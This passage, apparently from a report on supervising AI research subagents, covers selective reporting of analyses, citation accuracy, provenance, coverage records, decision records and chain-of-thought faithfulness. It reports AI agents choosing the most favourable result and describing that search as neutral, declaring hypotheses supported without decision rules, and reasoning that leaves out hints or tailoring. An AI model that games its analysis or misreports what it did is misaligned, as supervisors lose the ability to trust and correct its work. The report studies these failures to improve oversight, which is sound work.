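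In the simulated trials, the correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's rate of false positives from 98% to 5.1%. However, the corrected test missed more real effects than a test of employment chosen in advance. When the simulated programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected an effect in 49.5% of trials, compared with 78.8% for the test chosen in advance. When the programme raised employment by 9.6 points, the figures were 87.9% and 99%.

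The method relies on several assumptions:

- Nobody revised the brief after seeing results.
- The p-value would be accurate if the agent had fixed the analysis in advance.
- The data consist of independent units. Pupils at the same school resemble one another, so the tutoring subsamples would have to contain whole schools.
- The agent selects in much the same way on a small subsample as on the full data.
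- The agent chooses the analysis often enough for the replays to measure.
- The agent accurately describes which analysis it chose.

The first assumption can easily fail in delegated work. If an orchestrator dislikes a result and sends the subagent back with a new brief, it is also selecting among results, and replaying the subagent alone won't detect that. The fifth assumption often failed in the simulated trials. For 19 of GPT-6-Luna's 99 analyses, none of the 640 replays chose the original analysis again, so nothing could be estimated.

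Replays also take a lot of time. The researchers used at least 240 for each agent-written analysis in the simulations and 3,000 for the minimum-wage result. In some experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the finished code took to run.

The m-value and λ can lead to different conclusions about the same result. The researchers asked GPT-6-Luna to prepare a brief for a pro-immigration group and lead with the most compelling finding. It ran the same statistical model on six survey questions and chose the one about unemployment because "it has the clearest negative estimate". Its notes also described the search as "a breadth check, not a result-driven decision". λ was 2.42, and the p-value rose from 0.012 to 0.030. Yet the m-value was an unremarkable 0.23, because other agents often found results at least as negative. The replays detected selection that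 a comparison with other agents' results would have missed.

### Studies in which the estimates hardly moved

Pressure doesn't always change an agent's estimates. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the immigration question to Claude Code and Codex, running each agent 20 times under each prompt. One prompt told the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. For both agents, the average estimate and the number of runs that concluded in favour of that hypothesis barely changed.

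Another prompt told the agents to try several defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates again changed little. The share of significantly negative estimates rose from 18.7% to 26%, within the margin of error. But the number of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 2 to 18 out of 20, while for Codex the number rose only from 3 to 5.

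Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in Claude Code mainly to missing decision rules. Under the neutral prompt, many of its plans included a rule for what would count as support, such as at least four of six estimates being negative and significant. Under the confirmatory prompt, 12 of the 20 plans had no such rule, and Claude Code declared support in at least 10 of those runs. But missing rules can't be the whole explanation. Nine plans under the neutral prompt also had no rule, and Claude Code declared support in only two of those runs. Under the confirmatory prompt it declared support in 18 runs, so it must have done so in at least 6 of the 8 that had a rule. A supervisor should therefore reapply the rule to the estimates, not just check that one exists.

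These findings don't rule out selection among models. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged across all the models in each run, so their measure would not detect an agent that ran an ordinary mix of models and put the most favourable one first. Miao and colleagues looked at the single model each agent chose, and reminded each agent of its assigned perspective in every round. They also cite two earlier studies in which a suggested direction alone shifted agents' results only modestly.

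The effect of an assigned belief also depends on the model. *Inference after coding agents* repeated the persona experiment with a corrected version of the immigration data. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model Miao and colleagues had used, 22 of the 37 accepted analyses were significant in the direction of the assigned belief. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, none were.

But GPT-6-Luna also produced the 98% false-positive rate when asked for a compelling finding. On the minimum-wage data, Sonnet 5.5 declined to lead with the strongest result in 97% of replays and had a λ of 1.00, but it reported significant results in 74% of the simulated trials. Supervisors can't assume that a model which resisted selection on one task will resist it on the next.

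### What the attempt record should contain

An attempt record has four parts. For the tutoring programme, it might look like this:

| Part | Tutoring example |
|---|---|
| The plan, and when the subagent fixed it | Saved at 10:02, before the data became available at 10:05. Compare reading scores at all schools, controlling for earlier scores. Answer "yes" only if the gain is at least 2 points and p ≤ 0.05. |
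| Every attempt, with its result | Model 1 (as planned): 1 point, p = 0.61. Models 2 to 12: one row each. Second dataset: failed to load. |
| The selection rule | Reported the model with the lowest p-value. |
| Changes after seeing data | After model 4, dropped schools with fewer than 50 pupils. Reason given: noisy scores. |

With this record, the supervisor can compare the reported 6 points with the 1 point from the planned model. Dropping small schools may have been sensible, but the subagent chose to do it only after running four models.

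The plan should include the decision rule as well as the model, since Claude Code's verdicts changed while its estimates stayed about the same. It should also specify which records the subagent will exclude and how it will treat missing data.

The record of each attempt should show how it differed from the others. In the study by Miao and colleagues, the agents saved a table with one row for each statistical model. Each row listed the estimate, its standard error and p-value, the outcome, the measure of immigration, the type of model, the countries and years, the controls and the number of observations. The harness can also save the code behind each row, so the supervisor doesn't have to rely on the subagent's own list. A similar table would work for a subagent that tries several datasets, software pipelines or benchmarks and reports only one.

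*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) provides a template for researchers who study AI agents' behaviour. It includes a history of pilot tests, where researchers report how many prompts and models they tried before settling on the final design. For delegated work, the equivalent is the number of earlier briefs and subagents that the orchestrator used on the same question. If it ran five subagents and kept one answer, the other four belong in the record. The template also separates analyses that test a hypothesis stated in advance from those that look for new hypotheses.

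A subagent should also record every robustness check it ran, because it could otherwise report only the favourable ones. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, testing whether language models' answers drift towards a number they have just seen. The results ranged from strong anchoring to the reverse effect. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as proof that the finding was general. If a subagent says its result "held in three models", the supervisor should check how many others it tried.

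### Preregistration, logging and replay

Preregistration means committing to a plan before seeing the data. It is the only one of the three methods that can prevent selection, and it takes little effort. Vaccaro cites evidence from research on people that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. Less selective reporting would produce this pattern, but researchers who preregister may also differ in other ways.

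The harness can first give a subagent only a description of the variables, then release the data once the subagent has saved its plan. Otherwise the subagent will probably look at the data before planning. In the minimum-wage study, GPT-6-Luna inspected the data within the first tenth of its steps in 94% of replays.

A plan doesn't limit what the subagent does afterwards. According to Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code's plans implied about 20 models per run, but it fitted about 53. The subagent should be allowed to fit extra models so that it can follow up something unexpected, but it should label them as exploratory and report the planned result whatever it shows. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* similarly proposes that analysts commit to one main analysis, list the findings that would make them distrust the result, and disclose everything they tried. The paper does not test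 whether this works with AI agents.

Full logging leaves the subagent free to explore, and the harness can do it with almost no overhead. The log shows that the subagent ran 12 models and can show when it changed direction, but not how far to discount the result. Somebody also has to read the log, and how much that helps depends on how much of the log reaches the supervisor.

Replay can quantify the discount even if nobody saved a plan. But λ applies only to results with a p-value, and estimating it takes hundreds of runs. Each agent in the study by Miao and colleagues cost about $1.68 and took about 15 minutes. At that price, 240 replays would cost about $400, which may be reasonable for a decision about school funding but not for a routine question.

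Testing the chosen analysis on new data takes less work. In the simulated trials with no effect, the agents' finished programs gave significant results on only 4.1% to 5.9% of new datasets, even though the agents had selected those programs for their results on the original data. A harness can create a similar test by setting aside some of the schools at the start and running the subagent's final code on them once. Splitting the data leaves less for both the search and the test, so a real effect is easier to miss. The test also works only once, because if the orchestrator sees a disappointing result and asks the subagent to try again, the schools set aside become part of the search.

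## Tracing each claim to its source

The tutoring subagent cited three articles for the 6-point gain, in addition to its statistical model. A supervisor can use a citation to find the article, but the citation doesn't show that the article supports the sentence or where the article's figure came from.

### How often citations fail

AI research agents mostly cite real, relevant pages, but those pages often don't support the claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports. They checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the claim's topic, and whether it supported the claim's facts. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant. But the share of citations that supported the facts ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

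More searching made the citations less accurate. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of accurate citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant more than 92% of the time. A supervisor therefore can't assume that a long run was carefully sourced.

These figures may overstate the problem. A model judged the citations and counted uncertain cases as failures. A citation at the end of a passage was also treated as the source for every uncited sentence before it, even if the agent may not have meant it to support them all. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study.

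Other benchmarks give different figures, partly because they measure different things. In an example from *DeepTRACE* (2025), four of an answer's seven citations are correct, so its citation accuracy is 57%. But there are ten pairs of a statement and a source that supports it, and the answer cites only four of them, so its citation thoroughness is 40%. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) collects other results. On a 2025 benchmark, citation accuracy was 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. On a 2026 benchmark, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

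Citation recall is the share of claims needing a citation that are supported by one, so uncited claims also lower it. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured it in three open-source research systems that use an orchestrator and subagents. It was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

The researchers then compared each agent's output with its own inputs to find where the errors began. AI-Q's subagents write research notes that combine several documents, and 71% of the sampled sentences in those notes contained a mistake. For snippets taken word for word from a single document, the figure was 4%.

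Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's orchestrator the snippets instead of the notes. On a larger set of questions, citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and the share of citations that supported their claims rose from 87.6% to 94.1%. The standard errors are 2 to 4 points, so the gains could be much smaller or larger. But the change is simple to copy, because a subagent can return the passage itself along with its summary.

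### What makes a claim checkable

To check a claim, a supervisor needs:

- the exact passage or tool output behind it;
- the source and its version, preferably with a saved copy;
- the tool call that retrieved or produced it, with its arguments;
- every transformation since then, such as translation, rounding or summarising.

A web address alone isn't enough to trace a claim, because the page may change or disappear. Hirsch and colleagues checked claims against the text saved in each system's log instead of downloading the pages again. The log also let them discard citations to addresses the system had never retrieved. Some citations in MS-Agent's reports pointed to a subagent's notes instead of a source document, so a reader would have needed those notes to trace the claims further.

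W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, provides a general vocabulary for provenance. It has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a dataset or a sentence. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or entity, and can be a person, an organisation or running software. A few relations connect them:

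| Relation | Tutoring example |
|---|---|
| "used" | The page download used the address of article B. |
| "was generated by" | The saved copy of article B was generated by the download. |
| "was derived from" | The sentence in the report was derived from a passage in article B. |
| "was associated with" | The download was associated with the subagent. |
| "acted on behalf of" | The subagent acted on behalf of the orchestrator, which keeps some responsibility for the work. |

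*PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends this model to AI agents. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (2025) describes a system that records each tool call as an activity, its arguments as entities the activity used, and its results as entities the activity generated. A harness can fill in that part of the record from its log.

PROV treats different versions of something as separate entities. In one of W3C's examples, the BBC's news home page on 3 April 2012 is a different entity from the page on 4 April. If a newspaper corrects article B after the subagent reads it, the record should still point to the uncorrected version.

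PROV also distinguishes using something from deriving something from it. If a painter mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas, the painter has used the paint, but the painting does not derive from it. Similarly, a log may show that the subagent opened an article and then wrote a sentence, but the sentence may have come from somewhere else.

A sentence that comes from the article may still misstate it. If the article says "up to 6 points" and the report says "6 points", the report's figure derives from the article, but the article doesn't support it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds "support" and "contradict" to PROV's relations. It also labels each link by how it entered the record. The harness logs an "instrumented" link as it happens, a person or model judges an "inferred" link afterwards, and the agent itself asserts a "declared" link.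 Declared links, which include ordinary citations, are the weakest.

### Three articles and one press release

Suppose the tutoring report contains the sentence "Pupils gained about 6 points". The chain behind it might run as follows:

1. The sentence summarises a passage in article B: "Pupils on the programme gained 6 points in reading."
2. The passage is a quotation from the copy of article B that the harness saved at 10:12.
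3. A page download generated that copy, using the article's address. The subagent made the download on behalf of the orchestrator.
4. The journalist took the figure from a press release by the company that runs the programme.
5. The company took it from its own results, which the subagent never saw.

The harness can log the download and check that the passage appears in the saved copy. The subagent declares that its sentence summarises the passage, and a reviewing model can check whether the passage supports the sentence.

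No log of the run contains the fourth link, because the journalist wrote the article before the run began. Somebody has to infer it from the text. For example, Article B may mention a company statement, or all three articles may contain the same quotation from the company's director. The subagent should then open the press release and add it to the record.

Suppose the press release says that the 6-point gain applied only to pupils who attended at least 30 sessions. All three articles left that out, so the report did too. A supervisor who checked the report's sentence against article B would find no discrepancy.

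The press release also changes how strongly the three articles support the claim that the programme works. Suppose the supervisor starts with even odds, and such an article is three times as likely to appear when the programme works as when it doesn't. One article makes the odds 3 to 1, or 75%. Three independent articles would make them 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, or about 96%. But if journalists would have repeated the press release whether or not it was true, the second and third articles add no evidence, and the probability stays at 75%.

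### When subagents agree

An orchestrator can make the same mistake with subagents. If it asks three of them about the programme and each finds a different one of the articles, it will receive three matching answers with no citations in common. The answers will look like independent confirmation unless the record goes back to the press release.

Agents can also share evidence that one of them has already processed. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *A Design Space for Data Agents*, examined the code of the ten highest-ranked systems in KDD Cup 2026, a competition in which agents answered questions using collections of tables, documents and videos. Six systems reused prepared evidence, such as tables extracted from documents, across attempts at the same question. Seven kept a record of where their evidence came from, including four of the six that reused it.

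By default, the runner-up aimed for four attempts that agreed, with a limit of ten. But its attempts reused the same extracted tables, so if the extraction had misread a figure, all four could have agreed on a wrong answer.

The winning system used five rounds of voting to choose the tables for each question. Li and colleagues compared its choices with reference lists for 33 questions and found that it had left out a listed table for five of them. In two of those cases, all five rounds had left the table out.

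Provenance lets an orchestrator check whether matching answers share a source before it counts them as separate evidence. The seventh-ranked system recorded which tool produced its result and with what arguments, which allowed it to regenerate the complete result at submission. Li and colleagues suggest that if someone corrects an extracted table, the provenance record could also be used to identify which later results need recalculating.

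The competition doesn't show that provenance improves accuracy. The systems ranked fourth, fifth and sixth kept no provenance, and they finished ahead of four systems that kept it.

### What "not found" can mean

The tutoring subagent might add that it found no evidence against the programme. That could describe several different situations:

| What happened | Clearer wording | What the supervisor can conclude |
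|---|---|---|
| The subagent searched and nothing turned up. | "Not found in these 14 searches" | There may be no such evidence, if these searches would probably have found it. |
| It did not search. | "Not searched" | Nothing |
| It found a document that failed to load. | "Found, but could not open" | The document may contain the evidence. |
| It found a document and did not open it. | "Found, but not opened" | The same, and another subagent can probably read it. |

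*Retrievable but Unencountered* (2026), a literature review, asks readers to take every negative statement in it as "not located under the protocol". It also records whether the researchers could read each source in full, could read only the abstract, or knew of it only from another paper. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, gives its citation checker a similar rule: "Failed acquisition is not contradiction." The checker uses a separate label when it has too little of a source to judge a claim.

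In a case from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), an agent running on GLM-5.2 had to estimate the greenhouse-gas emissions from producing argan oil. It stopped looking for energy data after one search found none. The key paper was behind a paywall, so the agent never read its methods or data. It used figures for rapeseed and coconut oil instead, and disclosed this as a limitation.

The disclosure was honest, but the answer was still poor. The log contained no results from the standard databases of such figures. An orchestrator with this information could have sent another subagent to search them.

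A log lists only the searches that a subagent ran. The orchestrator should therefore list in its brief the places it expects the subagent to search, so that the harness can compare the log with that list and identify any places the subagent didn't search.

Records can also go missing. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that an audit record must distinguish "this record is missing" from "no action occurred here". Tallam's design links each record to related ones, so an auditor who has only some of them can see which others should exist. For the tutoring subagent, the harness could number the searches from 1 to 14. If number 10 is missing, the supervisor knows a record was lost. If number 10 is present but lists no results, the search ran and returned nothing.

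### The PRISMA flow diagram

Systematic reviews, which try to find and assess all the research on a question, already have a template for a coverage record in the flow diagram from the PRISMA reporting guidelines. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* says the diagram should count the records that reviewers identified, removed as duplicates, screened, excluded, could not retrieve and included. It should also give the main reasons for excluding full texts and, where relevant, separate exclusions by people from those by software.

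The counts can expose a serious weakness in a review. *Palliative and end-of-life nursing care in Saudi Arabia* identified 412 records and, after removing duplicates and screening the rest, sought the full text of 114. It couldn't retrieve 100 of those (88%), and it included all 14 that it did retrieve. Without the diagram, a reader might not have realised that so many papers were missing.

For the tutoring subagent, the same template might look like this:

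| Stage | Count |
|---|---|
| Results from 14 searches | 40 |
| Duplicates | 9 |
| Distinct results | 31 |
| Passed over after reading the title and snippet | 26 (no reasons recorded) |
| Opened | 5 |
| Opened but not used | 2 (one on mathematics, one on a different programme) |
| Cited | 3 |
| Original sources behind the cited articles | 1 press release (not opened) |
| Datasets | 1 loaded, 1 failed |
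| Places named in the brief but not searched | 1 (the education ministry's evaluations) |

The row for original sources adapts another PRISMA rule. Rethlefsen and Page (2022) explain in *PRISMA 2020 and PRISMA-S* that reviewers should count studies separately from reports. A study with results published after three months and again after two years counts as one study and two reports.

Rethlefsen and Page also point out that Google shows at most 1,000 results for any search, so reviewers should never report more than that. Subagents' search tools often have much lower limits. If a tool finds 2,300 matches and displays three, the coverage record should include both numbers.

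The harness should calculate these counts, because agents may not keep them consistent. *PARIS* (Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an orchestrator and 15 specialised agents carry out a systematic review. The researchers audited two complete runs and found that the search had missed records and that the counts had become inconsistent as work passed between agents. The system fully supported 8 of PRISMA's 27 reporting items and partly supported another 11.

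The audits also found gaps in the record of human decisions, but one human checkpoint proved useful. In the first run, the system paused before writing so that a person could review the collection of studies, which contained only one from before 2023. The improvements chosen at that point raised the number to 19.

### Accurate quotations from a one-sided sample

A report that traces every claim to its source can still mislead. Every quotation may be accurate and every source may support its claim, but the subagent may have read an unrepresentative set of documents, partly because of the order in which it opened them.

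Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, measure the problem by fixing a pool of documents in advance. Each document gets a score from −1 (strong evidence against a claim) to +1 (strong evidence for it). They compare the pool's average with the average for the documents the agent opened. If a pool contains four documents scored +1 and six scored −1, its average is −0.2. An agent that opens only three of the supporting documents will get an average of +1, and all of its citations may still be correct.

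The researchers also propose a way to estimate the pool's average from what the agent read. A model first predicts the score of every document, including those the agent never opened. The opened documents then show how far the predictions were off:

estimate = average prediction + (1/K) × sum of (actual score − predicted score) ÷ (N × p × s)

N is the number of documents in the pool and K is the maximum number of search rounds. For each opened document, p is the probability that the agent would choose it in that round, and s is the probability that the search would reach that round. Dividing by p gives more weight to a document that the agent was unlikely to open, because it represents similar documents that the agent missed. The full method also shrinks the correction, since a few unlikely choices could otherwise distort the estimate.

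On 200 questions from medical reviews, the method reduced the average error from 0.174 to 0.158. It also made the estimate depend less on whether supporting or opposing documents came first in the rankings, reducing the difference between the two orders from 0.245 to 0.148. On a set of debate questions, with a publicly available research agent, the method reduced the error by 60% and the effect of ranking by 87%.

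A supervisor can rarely apply this method directly, because the open web has no fixed pool of documents and a harness doesn't normally know the probability that a subagent would open each one. Xiao and colleagues also weight every document equally, so three copies of a press release would count three times unless someone adjusted the weights.

A simpler check is to read a random sample of the results the subagent passed over. If half of the 26 in the tutoring example were evidence against the programme, a sample of five would miss all of them only about 2% of the time. But if the evaluation that found "no measurable difference" were the only evidence against it, the sample would include it only about 19% of the time. To find a single document like that, the supervisor would do better to read all 26 snippets.

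## Recording decisions and intermediate states

In its attempt record, the tutoring subagent wrote that it dropped schools with fewer than 50 pupils after its fourth model because of "noisy scores". The planned model had already given p = 0.61, so a supervisor can't tell from this explanation whether the noise or the disappointing result prompted the change. To judge the decision, the supervisor needs to know what else the subagent considered and what would have made it choose differently.

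### Which decisions to save

A long run can contain hundreds of small choices, and a record of every one would be nearly as long as the trace. Five kinds are worth saving, because they can change the result and the final report often hides them:

| Decision | Tutoring example | What the report may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Change of plan | Drops the small schools after model 4 | The plan included them |
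| Discarded hypothesis | Rejects the idea that the schools in the programme were already improving | The rival explanation, and the evidence against it |
| Choice of method | Controls for earlier scores | The other methods it considered |
| Irreversible action | Overwrites the original data with a cleaned copy | What the original contained |
| Stop | Finishes after 14 searches, with the evaluation unopened | What it still doubted |

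Each record should hold the options, the choice, the reason, a confidence level and any unresolved doubts. The subagent should write the record before acting, because after seeing the result it can change its stated reason to fit. Before an irreversible action, the harness should also copy whatever the action will change.

A final state can't replace a record of decisions and intermediate states, because very different runs can end in the same state. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company's agent that looks up customer records and then sends an email. The log shows both actions, but it omits that a policy check blocked a different email the agent first tried to send, and that a person then approved a modified version. Without a record of those steps, an auditor can't tell whether the agent sent an ordinary email or found a way around the policy.

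### The condition that would reverse a choice

Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes that the record of every consequential choice in delegated work should include the condition that would have changed the choice, in a form that a third party can test.

Suppose an agent reports that it resolved a conflict between two versions of a file by keeping the newer one. That could be an honest account or a way to avoid further questions. If the agent adds that the older version still used a part of the software that no longer exists, a supervisor can check this and infer that the agent might have kept the older version if it had still worked. Lumbroso argues that unless a report states or implies a condition that would have changed the decision, nobody can distinguish the decision from a rubber stamp, an approval that would have been given whatever the content. A fluent explanation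 can't replace such a condition, because explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong answers as well as right ones.

The paper's example of a suitable record has five parts: options, recommendation, rationale, confidence and falsifier. The falsifier is the evidence or changed circumstance that would cause the agent to revise its recommendation. For the small schools, the record might look like this:

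| Part | Tutoring example |
|---|---|
| Options | A: keep all schools. B: drop schools with fewer than 50 pupils. C: keep all schools but give larger ones more weight. |
| Recommendation | B, chosen by the subagent |
| Rationale | Average scores at small schools swing widely from year to year. C would reduce the problem but not remove it. |
| Confidence | Medium. The subagent has not checked whether small schools differ in other ways. |
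| Falsifier | If scores at small schools vary no more than scores at large ones, choose A. |

The supervisor can independently test the subagent's stated reason for dropping small schools by comparing how much scores vary at small and large schools. If scores vary no more at the small schools, the reason is wrong, whatever actually led the subagent to drop them.

Falsifiers are easy to get wrong. "If this is wrong, we will have to rerun eight models" describes the work that reversing the choice would involve, but not what observation would reverse it. Lumbroso reports an audit of ten falsifiers written in real use, all of which had this fault. A harness should therefore do more than check that the field contains text. It could prompt a second model to name an observation that would reverse the choice, and send the record back if the model can't find one.

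Agents can report unresolved doubts under confidence. A related convention requires every completion report to list what the agent did not verify. For the tutoring programme, that would include the evaluation the agent did not open and the dataset that failed to load.

### Testing whether the record predicts behaviour

An agent could fill in all five parts convincingly without describing how it really chose. Lumbroso therefore proposes a reconstruction test:

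1. A second reader, who may be a person or a model, sees only the record. Given a hypothetical change to the task, the reader predicts whether the choice will change and says which part of the record supports the prediction.
2. The harness runs the original model again from the saved brief, once unchanged and once with the change. Neither run sees the record. The supervisor then compares the prediction with what the model chose.

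Some of the changes should matter according to the record, and others should make no difference. For the small schools, a supervisor might try three:

| Change | Prediction from the record | Possible explanation if the prediction fails |
|---|---|---|
| Scores at small schools are as stable as at large ones | Keeps all schools | The falsifier is decorative |
| The schools have different names | Drops the small schools | The subagent's choice varies from run to run |
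| The planned model gave p = 0.02 instead of 0.61 | Drops the small schools | The result influenced the choice |

The third change addresses the supervisor's original suspicion. The subagent recorded noise as its only reason for the choice, so a different p-value should not affect that choice. If the subagent keeps all the schools when the planned model gives a significant result, it probably had another reason that it did not record.

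The subagent made this choice after four models, so a new run from the original brief might never reach it. The harness would need to restart from a copy of the subagent's context just before the decision, which is a practical reason to save intermediate states as well as decision records. As in any replay, the harness also has to run both versions several times. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as definitive evidence about an explanation.

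Supervisors should investigate a failed prediction before drawing conclusions from it. The record may have omitted a reason, the new run may have lacked some context, or the model may have been right to ignore a badly chosen condition. Even if the prediction succeeds, the agent's premises may have been false.

Sometimes the record supports only a partial prediction. In Lumbroso's worked example, an agent chooses a login method for a phone app partly because it suits phones. The falsifier covers replacing the phone app with a web version but not adding one beside it, though a reader can still infer from the rationale that the agent should reconsider in that case. If the record supports no prediction at all, the supervisor should report that separately and not count it as a prediction of no change.

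### What supports the proposal

Nobody has yet run the reconstruction test on the cases in the paper, including the worked example. Lumbroso describes three episodes of delegation from personal experience and presents them as illustrations, not controlled evidence. In one, an AI system set up a software project in a few hours and left six decision records with questions for Lumbroso, who answered them by phone. One answer later led the system to find and fix a bug. But a skilled user with a capable model might have got good results without the records.

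A public record from another of the author's projects shows how stated reasons can help. A draft recommended switching off an option by default. A collaborator checked the code and found that the option had already been off since 2022, so the author withdrew the recommendation. The record includes both the mistake and the correction, so later readers can see why the recommendation was dropped.

The paper also describes judges in Virginia who saw a recommendation, based on a risk score, to give some offenders an alternative to prison. They could follow or ignore it within the sentencing guidelines without giving a reason. A later study found that Black defendants received sentences 12–24% longer than white defendants with the same risk score. The pattern was visible only in the aggregate, and no record explained the individual choices. The study can't show that requiring reasons would have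 reduced the gap.

More direct evidence on whether models can name the condition that would change their own answers is discouraging. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models by having them make predictions, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000, and then change the details to flip the prediction. On the income task, 97% of the changes worked on average, but they were often far larger than necessary. When asked to make a house expensive, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest house available 46% of the time. When the models were asked for the smallest change that would work, their success rate on the income task fell to 36%.

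A falsifier, meaning a result that the subagent says would have changed its answer, can also be uninformative or wrong. "If every school's scores had fallen, I would have answered no" is probably true but gives the supervisor little information. A more precise condition may be wrong, because the subagent might have given the same answer even if the condition had been met.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten older models and found that each doubling in size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of edits that flipped the model's own answer. Asking a model to identify its main reasons before editing made its edits more like human explanations, but those edits flipped its answer less often. A supervisor therefore can't judge a falsifier by how reasonable it sounds.

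### A formal record of each step

A decision record depends on what the subagent writes. Nian and colleagues define an execution record that a harness can largely compile from its log. They represent a run as:

X = (A, S, ψ, ρ)

A is the set of participants, including agents, tools and people, and S is the sequence of steps. The function ψ assigns each step to a phase of the run. The function ρ gives each step's chain of responsibility, from whatever carried it out back to whoever started the task. Each step also has a type, an input, an output, a time and a context. The fifth tutoring model might appear as follows:

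| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Type | Fit a statistical model |
| Input | The code for model 5, and scores from schools with at least 50 pupils |
| Output | The estimate and its p-value |
| Time | 10:31 |
| Context | Exploratory analysis, no approval requested |
| Chain of responsibility | Statistics tool, subagent, orchestrator, user |

A log may capture only part of this. Nian and colleagues define five dimensions of auditability, which together determine whether an auditor can reach a defensible verdict from the log:

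| Dimension | Question | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the log, and share of their necessary fields that survive |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases covered, such as retries and approvals |
| Policy checkability | Did it follow the rules? | Share of rules that the log can settle |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain |
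| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the log? | Strength of protection against later changes |

Suppose the log covers all 33 of the tutoring subagent's main actions: 14 searches, 5 documents opened, 2 attempts to load data and 12 models. Its coverage of actions is 100%. But suppose each model needs four fields (data, code, result and time), the log has only the result and time, and the entries for the other 21 actions are complete. The average share of required fields recorded per action is then (21 × 1 + 12 × 0.5) ÷ 33, or about 82%.

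The missing fields may be the ones that matter, even though that figure sounds high. If the orchestrator's rule is "do not change the sample without approval", an auditor can't tell from this log whether the subagent obeyed it. Nian and colleagues prove more generally that a log can't show whether an agent followed a rule if none of the relevant steps includes a field the rule depends on, however many events the log contains.

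The researchers have not yet fully audited a deployed system along all five dimensions, and their supporting evidence comes from their own tools. In one test of these tools, checking and recording each tool call before it ran added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, so detailed records need not slow an agent much.

The execution record has no field for the alternatives an agent considered or its reasons, so it complements the five-part record rather than replacing it. If the subagent saves each decision through a tool call, the harness will log the time of the call. The supervisor can then see whether the subagent explained dropping the small schools before or after model 5 produced its result.

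### Written reasoning as the record

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can leave out what influenced the answer, so it may be an incomplete record of the model's decisions even if the harness can save it without extra work.

Researchers usually test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by asking it a question with and without a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer when given the hint, its reasoning counts as faithful only if it acknowledges the hint. In early tests of this kind, in 2023, models often followed a hint without mentioning it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

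*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, but this doesn't show that it had become more faithful, because Young's hints were more explicit and the model that judged the reasoning used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The scores also depend on how the reasoning is judged, since a second method put the average across all 12 models at 82.6% instead of 69.7%.

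The models mentioned the hint in 53.9% of cases when it was a professor's opinion, but in only 35.5% when it was that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. An orchestrator may influence subagents in a similar way when it passes on earlier notes or mentions the answer it expects.

Even when the reasoning mentions a hint, the final answer often doesn't. In a rougher keyword test, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but the questions asked for one choice out of four, which gave the models little reason to discuss influences. Either way, a supervisor who sees only the final message may miss information in the reasoning.

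*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, August 2026) is closer to a subagent's work, because some of the influences came through tools. The researchers gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as whether a county should resettle refugees. Each model also received information about the user's views, either in the user's message or through a tool. This information was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the user's preference. For answers that followed the preference, the researchers measured how often the model's reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer.

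All 15 models stated the decision less often when the information came through a tool, with gaps from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference. A subagent gets most of its evidence through tools and must interpret much of it, so its written reasoning may be least complete where a supervisor most needs it.

Gema and colleagues also calculated how often an answer followed the preference without any such statement:

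unstated influence = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those that state the decision)

If half the answers follow the preference and 40% of those do not state the decision, the rate is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. This rate was 3 to 21 points higher for tools than for user messages.

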